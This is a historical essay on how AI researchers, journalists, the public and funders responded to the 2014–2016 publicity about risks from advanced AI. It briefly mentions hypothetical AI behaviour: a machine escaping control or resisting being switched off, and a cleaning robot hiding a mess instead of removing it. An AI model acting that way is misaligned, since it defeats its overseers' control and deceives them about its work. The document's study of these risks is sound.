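Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, sent staff to the San Juan conference and reviewed the subject later that year. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, it wrote that it was still unsure how far the letter's signatories saw themselves as supporting research on loss of control. It thought the letter was a reason for concern either way, because either experts took the danger seriously or the people best placed to examine it had signed without thinking about it. That is a fair argument for a funder looking for neglected problems, but it doesn't help much in judging the backlash, since a researcher who signed without much thought may have had no opinion of the headlines.

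### Soares's account of San Juan

Soares wrote for MIRI that he had arrived in San Juan for the conference "expecting to field objections" to the idea that superintelligent machines were a serious risk. Instead, he found "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead" and a shared wish to work on them. He expected people to look back on the conference as the birthplace of the alignment field.

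There are three reasons to discount this account. Soares was about to ask his readers for money, and a story about sceptics who came round would especially have appealed to MIRI's donors. The organisers had also chosen the guests, and anyone who thought the subject ridiculous could have declined to come. And the consensus that "many challenges lie ahead" is so broad that Etzioni or Goertzel could have agreed with it.

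By July 2015 Selman, who remembered the mood at Asilomar in 2009 as "it's not going to happen", had become a research adviser to MIRI, as had Russell. Selman had helped to organise the San Juan conference, so he may have been sympathetic before it began. But a senior computer scientist who advises a small and rather odd institute is taking some risk with his reputation.

Soares's account also suggests, though he did not discuss this, that the headlines had not put the field's leaders off the subject. By the time the guests arrived in January, Musk had made his remark about the demon and Hawking had warned about the end of the human race. If those remarks had turned the leaders against the subject, they would probably have declined a long weekend with Musk and Bostrom. The conversations on the beach may explain why the guests agreed by the time they left, but they can't explain the high attendance.

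### The public critics

Other researchers expressed annoyance. On 11 November 2014, less than three weeks after Musk's remark, Rodney Brooks published *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* on Robohub. Brooks had directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He began by complaining about a run of press articles and about prominent people "who are in tech but not AI", and advised everyone to relax.

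His reasons were technical. Deep learning could teach a machine to tell whether a picture showed a cat, but the machine did not know what a cat was, and the technique gave it no intentions. A Roomba could not distinguish a person from any other obstacle, and did not know that houses existed. A machine that wished people harm would need intentions, an understanding of human behaviour and some means of acting on the world. Brooks thought this would most likely take centuries, and called worrying about it now "pure fear mongering" and an immense waste of time. He also cited a study of 95 past predictions about human-level AI, in which experts had done no better than anyone else, and concluded that nobody knew when it would arrive. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with his own forecast of centuries. Brooks (2015) made a related complaint in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates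 Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, an essay for the online magazine Edge, that people see a machine do one task well and credit it with the wider abilities a person would have.

Edge had already published a longer attack on 14 November 2014, by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Its editor wrote that Lanier had come to see him with news reports about Musk and Hawking on his mind. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) objected to a mythology in which machines become a superior form of life, which he thought enthusiasts and alarmists shared. He did not object to the technology itself, some of which he had helped to develop. He thought the mythology hid the people who made the machines work. Translation software, for example, depends on translations that companies copy every day from millions of human translators without paying them.

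Lanier also addressed the fear of a takeover by supposing that anyone could print a small drone that kills people. He argued that it would hardly matter whether terrorists or a computer program sent the drones out, because the danger lay in the device. He concluded that society should control the drones and stop arguing about the program. Luke Muehlhauser answered for MIRI that this was like saying humans rule the planet because of their hands and not their intelligence. Lanier was imagining a program that uses an existing weapon, whereas Bostrom's would be clever enough to find means that nobody had thought to control.

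Of the eighteen people who commented on Lanier's talk, only Brooks and Russell were prominent AI researchers, and they disagreed with each other, so the exchange is weaker evidence about the field than its fame suggests. Most of the others were physicists, psychologists, writers and entrepreneurs. Muehlhauser quoted and answered several of them in MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). The physicist Lee Smolin thought the worry rested entirely on Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power. Muehlhauser replied that it did not, and that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than leading AI researchers did. The psychologist Steven Pinker asked why clever robots would want to depose their masters, since such ambition was a product of human evolution. Muehlhauser answered that an AI needn't want power for its own sake, and repeated Bostrom's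 paperclip argument using a machine that calculates digits of pi instead of one that makes paperclips.

Brooks and Pinker both attacked the idea of a malevolent machine, which Bostrom had never proposed. They had some excuse, because most people had heard about the danger in a sentence or two from a celebrity, and Musk had talked about a demon. Muehlhauser suspected that some of the critics had not had time to read the book. The LessWrong commenter had feared much the same thing in 2013, when he imagined a clever student who hears a poor version of the argument and dismisses the good one along with it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, was an exception in the exchange, agreeing with Bostrom that the perils were as real as the benefits.

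### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and was now chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, became the best-known critic. When a reporter asked him about Musk and Hawking in early 2015, for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he spoke for "those of us shipping AI technology" and said he saw no realistic path from their present work to the danger the two men described. He soon wrote, in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, that worrying about evil superintelligence today "is like worrying about overpopulation on the planet Mars", where nobody has even landed.

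Ng gave a technical reason in an interview with Fortune (September 2015). Nearly all the commercial success of deep learning came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from many examples of inputs paired with correct outputs. People learn in many other ways, and he thought researchers did not yet have the right ideas for reproducing them.

Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars leaves open that the problem could arise one day, but it relies on the assumptions that settlers would see overpopulation coming for decades and could deal with it when it came. MIRI rejected both assumptions for AI. Muehlhauser did not expect human-level AI within the next decade or two, but he wrote that he wanted more safety work at once because the problem looked harder than climate change and would need several decades of preparation. He and Ng therefore disagreed less about when human-level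 AI would arrive than about how much warning people would get and whether anyone could do useful work before it existed.

LeCun seems to have held a milder version of Ng's view. In the LessWrong discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"), a commenter summarised a video in which LeCun said human-level AI was not near but agreed with Musk that important issues would arise once it was near. According to the commenter, LeCun thought people should talk about the risk but not yet act on it, because the public overestimated it. If the summary is accurate, he could consistently sign a letter in favour of research.

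Some researchers had a more practical worry about funding. AI had gone through several "winters", periods when the field had promised too much and disappointed funders withdrew, companies failed and careers were ruined. Lanier blamed these on the same mythology that he saw behind the warnings. A warning that machines may soon overpower humanity also raises expectations of what machines will soon do, so it made sense for researchers to fear another winter. Instead, investment in AI kept growing after 2015, and the systems improved faster than Brooks or Ng had expected.

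### Etzioni's poll

In March 2016, Etzioni tried to settle the argument with a survey. On his behalf, AAAI sent one anonymous question to 193 of its Fellows, researchers honoured for long records of important work. The question, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, named him as its author, and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows (41%) replied.

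| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review in September 2016, under a headline saying experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, which let him combine the last two groups and count 92.5% of the Fellows as agreeing with him.

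Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was counted among those who saw nothing to fear. Bostrom would probably have given the same answer, since he thought other experts' dates were too early. Dafoe and Russell wrote that the same figures would have supported the headline that 75% of experts considered superintelligence inevitable. They compared Etzioni with someone who tells nuclear engineers to stop studying meltdowns because electricity is useful.

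Another weakness of the poll is that each Fellow had to pick a single period. A researcher who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence within 25 years, and a 70% chance that it would take longer, would have to choose "more than 25 years", as would a colleague who was certain that it was a thousand years away. Their answers look the same in the poll, though only the first researcher has an urgent reason to worry. The poll is better evidence that a quarter of these senior researchers thought superintelligence would never arrive, and they presumably saw no need to prepare for it.

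Etzioni's article also contained the most openly hostile remark on record, a quotation from an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. In a response dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni said that he should not have used the remark and had apologised to Bostrom, who accepted. By then he was criticising the media at least as much as Bostrom. He agreed with Dafoe and Russell that the media had misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work, and added that a White House report on AI had somewhat eased his concern about this.

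### What researchers said in private

People who write articles about a controversy tend to have strong opinions, so private conversations are a useful check. In early 2016 Open Philanthropy was about to make AI risk a priority, after its co-founder Holden Karnofsky changed his mind about it. Its staff approached AI researchers they did not know well and made a particular effort to find sceptics. Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that they had asked for 35 conversations and held 25 so far. About three-quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers in companies, and the rest were with students and junior staff.

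Only a couple of the researchers Open Philanthropy spoke to were highly sceptical, fewer than it had expected. Most had not spent much time on the question but seemed broadly to support what Open Philanthropy wanted to do. But Karnofsky noted that a few well-known researchers who he thought might be highly sceptical had declined to talk.

The missing conversations can't reverse the result, however. If "a couple" means two and all ten people who had not yet talked were strong sceptics, there would have been twelve strong sceptics in a group of 35, or about a third. That is a worst case, since busy people turn down meetings for many reasons and the staff had sought out critics. The researchers also had good reason to be polite, because they knew they were talking to a foundation with money to spend on their field, and that bias is harder to correct.

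The most cited survey from before the wave is the one that Bostrom ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013. It included a group of the hundred most-cited living AI researchers, whose median answers gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half of those who replied in this group saw at least a 15% chance that the effect on humanity would be bad or catastrophic. Many leading researchers were therefore already uneasy before the publicity began.

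In 2016 Katja Grace and John Salvatier, of the forecasting project AI Impacts, ran a larger survey with Dafoe and two others. According to the blog Slate Star Codex, they contacted 1,634 researchers from major AI conferences and 352 replied, about 22%. The blog described this as a fairer cross-section of the field than the earlier survey, which had drawn many of its respondents from conferences on the future of AI. The questionnaire included a short argument by Russell that a machine very good at making decisions could be dangerous if its goals differed from ours. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that about 70% of those asked thought the argument pointed to an important problem, while 11% said it was not a real problem. Yet 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. Nearly half wanted society to give safety research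 a higher priority, and about one in eight wanted a lower one.

These answers resemble LeCun's position. Most researchers accepted that there was a problem but did not want to drop their own work for it. That is indifference more than hostility, and it probably existed before 2014. The two surveys cannot prove that it did, because Müller and Bostrom's survey used different questions and different respondents from the 2016 one. Researchers who find a topic interesting are also more likely to answer a questionnaire about it, so the true share of dismissive researchers in 2016 may have been higher than 11%.

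The same team repeated its survey in October 2023 and received 2,778 replies from people who had published at six leading venues. Almost 58% put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5% or more, BreezyScroll reported. A large majority wanted safety research to get more attention, although many of them still did not rate alignment above other open problems. By then researchers had seen chatbots write essays and computer code, so the answers are little evidence of what Musk and Hawking achieved nine years earlier, but they make it hard to believe that the publicity of 2014 left the field with a lasting aversion to the subject.

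### Workshops and research agendas

Researchers also began to include safety in their own conferences. In January 2015 AAAI held its first workshop on AI and ethics, where Soares gave a talk and MIRI and FHI researchers presented a paper on corrigible systems. Soares reported that summer that two other major conferences, IJCAI and NIPS, were planning their first sessions on AI safety. In June 2016 Jacob Steinhardt, the Stanford student who had visited MIRI in 2013, helped organise a workshop on reliable machine learning at ICML, another major conference.

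A workshop is a minor event at a large conference, which may host dozens of them, and a few enthusiasts can run one without their colleagues' support. But it gives doctoral students a respectable place to present papers, which is directly relevant to the fear that serious academics would avoid the subject to protect their reputations.

The timing also suggests that the publicity was only partly responsible. The AAAI workshop took place about three weeks after the San Juan conference, so the organisers must have planned it before the conference. McCorduck mentioned in November 2014 that AAAI had been holding panels on ethical questions for five years and intended to do more. Stanford had announced its One Hundred Year Study of AI, which also lists loss of control among its topics, before Russell and colleagues finished their document. The headlines may have helped these projects find an audience,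 but some AI researchers had begun work on them for their own reasons.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016, did the most to turn the subject into ordinary machine-learning research. Its six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper described five problems using the example of an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or cover up a mess so that it no longer saw one. It might need more supervision than people have time to give, try something dangerous in order to learn from it, or fail when it moved from an office to a factory. A graduate student could test all of these problems on a small system. The paper acknowledged fears about superintelligence but argued that researchers could study accidents productively without discussing such extreme cases.

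This could mean that the publicity had made Bostrom's vocabulary embarrassing. It could equally reflect good judgement about what machine-learning researchers find useful, which seems a sufficient explanation. The paper's origins also don't suggest that the headlines prompted it. Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who both co-wrote it, had gone to MIRI with Karnofsky in October 2013, seven months before the first warning. In 2015, Amodei was advising Open Philanthropy on AI risk while working at Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory. Ng was Baidu's chief scientist at the time, and his public scorn evidently did not stop Amodei from taking the problem seriously.

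The cautiously worded 2015 priorities document was still influencing research five years later. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda that expressed alarm much more openly, presented many of its proposals as ways of pursuing the priorities that Russell and colleagues had set out.

### How much backlash there was

The publicity provoked complaints. Brooks and Lanier wrote in direct response to it, Ng was answering questions about Musk and Hawking, and Russell and colleagues noted that people had called their research agenda "anti-AI", a description they "vigorously" rejected. But the complaints include no example of someone who had been neutral or friendly to safety research and turned against it because of the headlines. Lanier had been criticising similar ideas since at least 2000, when he published *One Half a Manifesto*. Brooks's objections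 came from decades of building robots, and he would presumably have made them to anyone who asked. Etzioni comes closest, because he signed the letter in January 2015 and attacked Bostrom in 2016, but he had dismissed the fear of machine intelligence well before the poll and never turned against making AI safe.

Publicity seems mainly to have given people who were already sceptical a reason to speak. This had a downside, since a student in 2015 was more likely to hear Ng's joke than to read the research priorities, and there would be no record of anyone the joke put off. But the same student could also see Hinton, Bengio and the president of AAAI on the other side. The fear of a general backlash looks mistaken for this period, though a few influential researchers did become publicly scornful.

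The researchers' scorn outlasted the wave of publicity. In March 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that Ng was still using the Mars comparison, which he applied to killer robots before warning that real robots would take people's jobs. A year later he told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that sentient AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. By then he was criticizing the publicity more sharply, saying that people were using the hype about evil AI to "whitewash" the loss of jobs. For many years, critics would likewise argue that distant dangers draw attention away from present ones.

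Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that the reaction could still get worse if media stories led to premature regulation, because researchers who opposed the regulation might become hostile to any discussion of the risks. If he was right about how hostility starts, the 2014–2015 publicity was a fairly weak test of the case for quiet work. Musk had asked for oversight, but the researchers who signed the letter had not, and scientists who disliked the headlines could ignore them and keep working.

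## How the media and the public responded

Most people never read the open letter or followed the arguments between researchers. They heard about AI risk from newspapers, television and websites. The fear of ridicule and the fear of public alarm are both about the effects of that coverage.

### Headlines and longer articles

News stories about AI risk in 2014 typically featured a famous man's most frightening recent remark. Kedmey's headline reported Musk's comparison of AI to summoning a demon, and the BBC's reported Hawking's warning about the end of mankind. Both were accurate, but other headlines changed the message. When Musk tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, Pasick's headline changed AI to "robots", a word Musk had not used. Splinter published Andrew Ng's answer to Musk and Hawking under the title *The case against killer robots*. Robots are easy to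 picture, and an editor can illustrate them with a still from a *Terminator* film. Bostrom's argument does not require robots, because a clever enough machine could do its damage over a computer network or by persuading people to help it.

The weapons letter of July 2015 added to the confusion because this time scientists really were writing about killer robots. Nerlich quoted two British reports from 2 August, a few days after the letter appeared. The Sunday Times described the signatories' call for a ban on autonomous weapons. The Times cited Musk's October 2014 remark about the "biggest existential threat" and wrote that AI was "taking the mantle from the hydrogen bomb". A reader of both could easily have concluded that the scientists wanted to ban the machines Musk feared.

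Calmer reports appeared in the same months. In December 2014 the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* began with the media excitement about Musk, Hawking and Bostrom, then turned to what leading AI scientists expected. A New York Times story that year, "Study to Examine Effects of Artificial Intelligence", reported that scientists were worried about lost jobs, robotic warfare and surveillance. In January 2015 Nigel Shadbolt, a British computer scientist, argued in The Guardian that quite stupid programs could become an existential risk if people used them on a large enough scale, just as Ebola and HIV do great harm without thinking.

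Nerlich considered Shadbolt almost alone in an increasingly alarmist press. That may be true of the British newspapers she searched, but some of the most careful writing appeared elsewhere. Also in January 2015, Tim Urban's blog Wait But Why published a two-part explanation of Bostrom's argument, illustrated with stick figures. In November the New Yorker printed Khatchadourian's profile of Bostrom, which described his transhumanist past and the doubts of AI researchers without mocking either. Both writers explained the reasoning that the headlines left out, but their pieces took an hour or so to read.

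### When the coverage changed

Several researchers have counted articles to find out what coverage was typical. The most detailed study from the period is Fast and Horvitz's *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Horvitz had convened the 2008–09 panel at Asilomar and signed the open letter, so he had an interest in how the press treated AI, but he and Fast left most of the judging to paid online workers. They collected every New York Times article from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million, and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated how relevant to AI and how optimistic each paragraph was, and marked which of a list of hopes and fears it expressed.

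The share of articles mentioning AI began to rise steeply in late 2009. Fast's *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, published on HackerNoon, put the 2016 share at more than four times the 2009 share. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years studied, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s.

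That last trend depends on few cases. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, and they counted a mention even if only one of the three workers had marked it. When they checked this rule on another fear, the military use of AI, about one in five of the marked paragraphs did not express it. The same error rate would remove about 44 of the 231. But they also trained a program on the labelled paragraphs, ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015, and found that the fear of losing control rose there too.

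The rise in coverage began in 2009, so Bostrom, Hawking and Musk cannot have started it. Fast and Horvitz were unsure of the cause, but noted that the rise followed the revival of neural networks and a front-page story about the Asilomar panel. They illustrated the fear of losing control partly with a 2009 article about scientists debating whether to limit their research. In a 2015 article they used to illustrate ethical worries, the reporter explained what led "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking to worry". Journalists had already begun to cover the fear of losing control before the publicity, which gave them famous people to quote about it.

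A second study of the same newspaper found that the main increase came later. Korneeva and Salge's *Tracing the Legitimacy of Artificial Intelligence* analysed 2,543 articles from 1980 to 2020. It included only articles that used terms such as "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" at least twice, which excluded, for example, a story about a lottery winner interested in AI. On this stricter count, the New York Times published 33 articles in 2014, 95 in 2015 and 552 in 2018. The two studies are compatible if passing references to AI grew from 2009 and articles mainly about AI multiplied from 2015.

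Coverage nearly tripled in the year after Musk's and Hawking's best-known remarks, as one would expect if the publicity had worked, but 2015 was also a year of rapid technical and commercial progress. Korneeva and Salge noted that Google had used AI only sporadically in 2012 and had more than 2,700 projects using it by 2015. About a third of the articles in their sample were about online services such as web search and social media. The number of articles also kept rising for three years after the publicity had passed, and a few remarks from 2014 are unlikely to have caused that.

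Nerlich's figures also suggest that the publicity did not make existential risk a regular topic for journalists. She searched a news database for English-language articles that contained both "existential risk" and a term for AI, and found over 2,000 since 2005, with the marked increase starting only around 2017. Her search would have missed any report that described the danger in other words, as many of the 2014 headlines did. Still, if the publicity had had that effect, the phrase should have become common sooner.

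### Was the subject ridiculed?

Later studies of British and American coverage agree that its tone was mostly favourable to AI. For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019), trained coders read 399 articles published in five newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018. Slightly more discussed benefits (52.9%) than risks (47.6%), and many discussed both. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study of British media, led by J. Scott Brennen at the Reuters Institute in Oxford, in which nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. Nielsen also cites a review of 30 studies, by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, that found largely positive evaluations of AI. An automated analysis of news from 1956 to 2018 found no support for the common belief that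 coverage of AI was negative.

These results are less useful for judging the effects of the publicity than they look. Most of the articles come from later years, when there was far more coverage. Of the 399 that Chuan and colleagues read, only ten date from 2014 and 24 from 2015. Even a perfect measure of tone would capture only the writer's attitude to AI, not to the people who worry about it. A columnist who laughs at Bostrom is usually optimistic about AI, while one who believes him is not, so if mockery and alarm had both increased in 2015, the average tone could have stayed the same.

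Counting positive and negative words is an even cruder way to measure tone. Korneeva and Salge used a standard dictionary that treats words beginning with "improve" or "brillian" as positive and those beginning with "abuse" or "suspicio" as negative. This method would score a warning that a machine might improve itself until it was more brilliant than its makers as positive. On average, 5.2% of the words in an article were positive and 2.3% were negative, with little change over time.

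References to films and science fiction are a more direct sign of ridicule, and some can be counted. Fast and Horvitz found that the newspaper's "science fiction" keyword was most strongly linked to AI in the early 1990s, long before the publicity. Chuan and colleagues classed science fiction as the main topic of only 15 of their 399 articles. Neither study covered pictures, though Nielsen confirms that some articles about extinction carried *Terminator* stills. A skeletal robot with red eyes may make a story look silly to one reader and frightening to another, so even a full count of the pictures would not show how readers took them.

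The fear of ridicule seems to have been wrong, at least about the press. When CSER opened in 2012, some tabloids treated it as a joke. By the end of 2015, the World Economic Forum and the New Yorker had explained the same worry to their readers as a serious question. The best-known joke of 2015, about overpopulation on Mars, came from an AI researcher, not a journalist. The fame of the people giving the warnings probably helped, since reporters would hesitate to laugh at Stephen Hawking as they might at an unknown institute.

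### Was it distorted?

The same fame also drew criticism. Vassilis Galanos, who studies how people come to count as experts, objected that celebrities without relevant knowledge had shaped the discussion. In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), Galanos compiled a chronology of the public warnings from 2014 to 2018, accepting that the commentators were experts in other fields but describing their knowledge of AI as "questionable". In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos added that Hawking and Musk had popularised doomsday scenarios despite having little or no knowledge of how to program AI.

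This is a fair description of Hawking's remark to the BBC and of most of what Musk said. It applies less well to the open letter or to the article Hawking wrote with Stuart Russell in The Independent. It also isn't obvious that programming is the relevant skill. Whether a very capable machine would resist being switched off is partly a question about goals and incentives, which a philosopher may be able to help answer. Rodney Brooks, who had spent decades building robots, was no more able than anyone else to show when human-level AI would arrive.

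The bigger problem was that the celebrities mostly gave no reasons. Chuan and colleagues measured something close to this by having coders score, on a three-point scale, how specifically each newspaper article discussed each risk and benefit. Job losses, privacy, misuse, ethical problems and the technology's shortcomings all scored higher than any of the benefits. Threats to human existence and runaway AI scored low, as newspapers rarely explained how a machine might escape control.

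The influence of famous people was also narrower than Galanos's criticism might suggest. Chuan and colleagues found that nearly two-thirds of articles cited somebody from a business, 29% cited a scientist and 24% cited some other kind of expert. Celebrities, who were counted separately, were not among the three most common kinds of source. Brennen's team found something similar in Britain, where a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Companies had much more influence than Musk and Hawking on how the public heard about AI in general, though the two men may have shaped how it heard about extinction.

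Open Philanthropy's two judgements about the coverage seem to conflict. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that efforts to raise the profile of AI risk had contributed "to some degree" to inaccurate or simplistic portrayals in the media. In Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute*, staff reported that popular articles had recently become somewhat more accurate about safety concerns and more sympathetic to the people who held them.

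The two accounts are compatible because Karnofsky was judging the portrayals the publicity had produced so far, while his colleagues were describing a recent change. Coverage can improve from a low starting point and still be poor. Neither text gives examples or counts, but Karnofsky's is more convincing. He was arguing for spending money on AI risk and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm that attention to it had done. The 2017 comment appears in a list of possible benefits of a grant that Open Philanthropy had made, and FLI's staff read the page before it went online. His colleagues admitted that they did not know how large the improvement was or whether the grant had helped.

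If the improvement was real, it may have owed as much to quiet work as to publicity. In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave journalists the example of a cleaning robot that hides a mess instead of removing it, which is easier to report accurately than a warning about a demon. This is a guess, because none of the content studies measured accuracy.

The best-supported complaint about the press is that it distorted the issue. Reporters wrote about robots instead of AI, confused autonomous weapons with loss of control, and repeated predictions of doom without the argument behind them. The organisers and speakers share the blame, since Musk himself chose the word "demon" and FLI published the two letters within seven months of each other.

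### Was the public alarmed?

In April 2015, three months after the open letter, Monmouth University asked Americans how worried they were that intelligent machines could one day threaten the existence of the human race. Any fear the headlines had caused should still have been visible, but 55% of respondents were either not too worried (28%) or not at all worried (27%). Another 44% were at least somewhat worried.

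Monmouth had no earlier answers to this question, so there is no way to tell how many of the 44% were already worried before Musk and Hawking spoke. An older question suggests that many Americans already distrusted AI. In 1987, the polling company Cambridge Reports found that 39% expected it to do more harm than good, 20% more good than harm, and 29% equal amounts of each. When Monmouth asked the same question in early 2023, 41% expected more harm and only 9% more good. Stein-Perlman (2023) noted in *The public supports regulating AI for safety* that the 2015 answers were similar to those from 2023. The share of optimists had therefore fallen a long way by 2015, but that could have happened at any time since 1987.

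In British polls from 2016, the share of people who saw AI as a threat to humanity depended heavily on the wording of the question. In March, Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016) reported a YouGov survey for the British Science Association in which 36% of people thought AI threatened humanity's long-term survival. But when YouGov asked Britons in 2016 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, only 5% chose robots or AI (YouGov, 2023). The results are consistent, because someone can agree that AI is a threat when a pollster suggests it and still think nuclear war or disease is more likely to kill everyone. The second question is a better test of alarm because it makes people compare AI with other dangers.

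People were more worried about their jobs than about extinction. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) gave further results from the British Science Association's survey. Sixty percent of respondents expected robots and AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years, compared with the 36% who saw a threat to survival, even though extinction had made the headlines.

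Worry about human survival increased later. By early 2023 the American figures had reversed, and Monmouth University (2023) found that 55% were worried and 44% were not. The poll reached 805 people by telephone, according to AI Impacts, and an eleven-point rise is unlikely to be sampling error in polls of about that size. The timing of the change is unclear from two American polls eight years apart, but YouGov asked its question about extinction repeatedly. After six years of tracking, it reported a sudden rise in concern about AI in 2023, with a ten-point increase in the share of Britons who named it.

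The obvious explanation for the increase in worry is ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. By the time of Monmouth's second poll, 60% of Americans had heard of it or of similar products. Newspaper coverage also became more alarmist. *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025) cites a count by Roe and Perkins which found that 37% of British headlines about AI from the first five months of 2023 contained warnings of impending danger. Researchers issued new public warnings that year too, but the best known came in March and May, after Monmouth had published its results, so much of the increase in worry, at least in the United States, came before them.

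The public alarm that critics of publicity feared would also have required people to act on their worry, and no large boycott or protest movement against AI companies followed the headlines of 2014 and 2015. In *Scary Robots*, Dihal warned of a less visible harm, that exaggerated fears could keep people from adopting useful systems such as better tools for medical diagnosis. The press did not encourage fear of medical AI, however. *Population health AI researchers’ perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* includes an analysis of 90 newspaper articles about AI in health, most of them British, of which 78 were hopeful and only four were negative.

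The public alarm that some had feared therefore did not occur in 2015 and 2016, though the polls show that many people were worried. A politician who wanted to regulate AI could have cited the 44 per cent of Americans who were concerned. But in Britain, the only place where a pollster asked people to rank the danger, very few put it near the top, so there was little reason to expect it to affect how they voted.

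## What funders did, and what the money bought

Few ordinary readers acted on the headlines, but some donors did, and spending on AI safety research rose quickly. Gifts are easier to trace than opinions because donors announce them and sometimes explain them in writing. They also provide the first real test of the fear of dilution, since the field had too little money before 2015 to attract opportunists.

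### From Musk's pledge to 37 projects

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced Musk's $10 million gift on 15 January 2015, four days after it published the open letter. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reproduces the announcement, in which Musk gave the letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He said he agreed with them. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) presents the letter, the research priorities document and the gift as results of the San Juan conference, and credits the conference with launching all of FLI's work that year.

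That account probably overstates the letter's influence. Musk had been warning about AI since August 2014, already advised CSER and had spoken at the conference, so he hardly needed a letter to convince him that the subject mattered. The press release crediting the letter was also publicity for it. But Musk still needed people to fund, and the signatures showed him that respectable researchers might accept his money.

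FLI put $6 million of the gift into a first round and kept the rest for later. It invited proposals for research projects by individuals or small teams, and for new centres that would study policy and forecasting. CSER said most of the money would go to technical research on AI and the remainder to fields such as law, economics and ethics. Wired, TechCrunch, Mashable and several other outlets reported the gift, which gave the competition free advertising (Galef, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*). Nearly 300 teams applied at short notice. According to Karnofsky's organisation, Open Philanthropy, they asked for almost $100 million in total, about seventeen times what FLI had to offer.

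Open Philanthropy followed the competition closely because it was considering adding its own money. It had grown out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded, and GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains the decision. Howie Lempel, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophes, read the first-round proposals with help from Dario Amodei, later a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They found significantly fewer very strong proposals than they had expected from FLI's estimate, but still concluded that $6 million would not cover all the promising ones. Around May they told FLI to expect at least $1 million more. In late June, Open Philanthropy's representatives sat in on the review panel's last meeting and settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel rated among the strongest.

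The extra money also solved an accounting problem. FLI had to spend Musk's $6 million evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, but some applicants wanted money for only one or two years. For example, if the panel had chosen projects that cost $2 million in the first year, including $500,000 for one-year projects, FLI would have had $500,000 left over in each of the next two years and could not have spent it earlier. It would have spent only $5 million of the $6 million. Open Philanthropy's money came without this restriction, so it could pay for the short projects. Lempel also asked applicants to spread short projects over more time, and many agreed.

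On 1 July 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) named 37 winning teams and said it planned to give them about $7 million. FLI's later summary, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, puts the total at $6.5 million. Roughly one in eight applicants won a grant. The winners included Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI; Manuela Veloso, a former AAAI president; and Francesca Rossi, then president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes all three praising the programme, though grant winners usually praise the programmes that fund them.

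The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists awards on a wide range of subjects. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI proposed to study how to align superintelligent systems with human interests. Owain Evans at Oxford wanted programs to infer what people value from their choices, while allowing for procrastination and bad planning. Veloso's team planned to make AI systems explain their decisions. A Stanford project dealt with the economic effects of AI, another team looked at human control over weapons, and Moshe Vardi of Rice University received $69,000 for a conference on the future of work.

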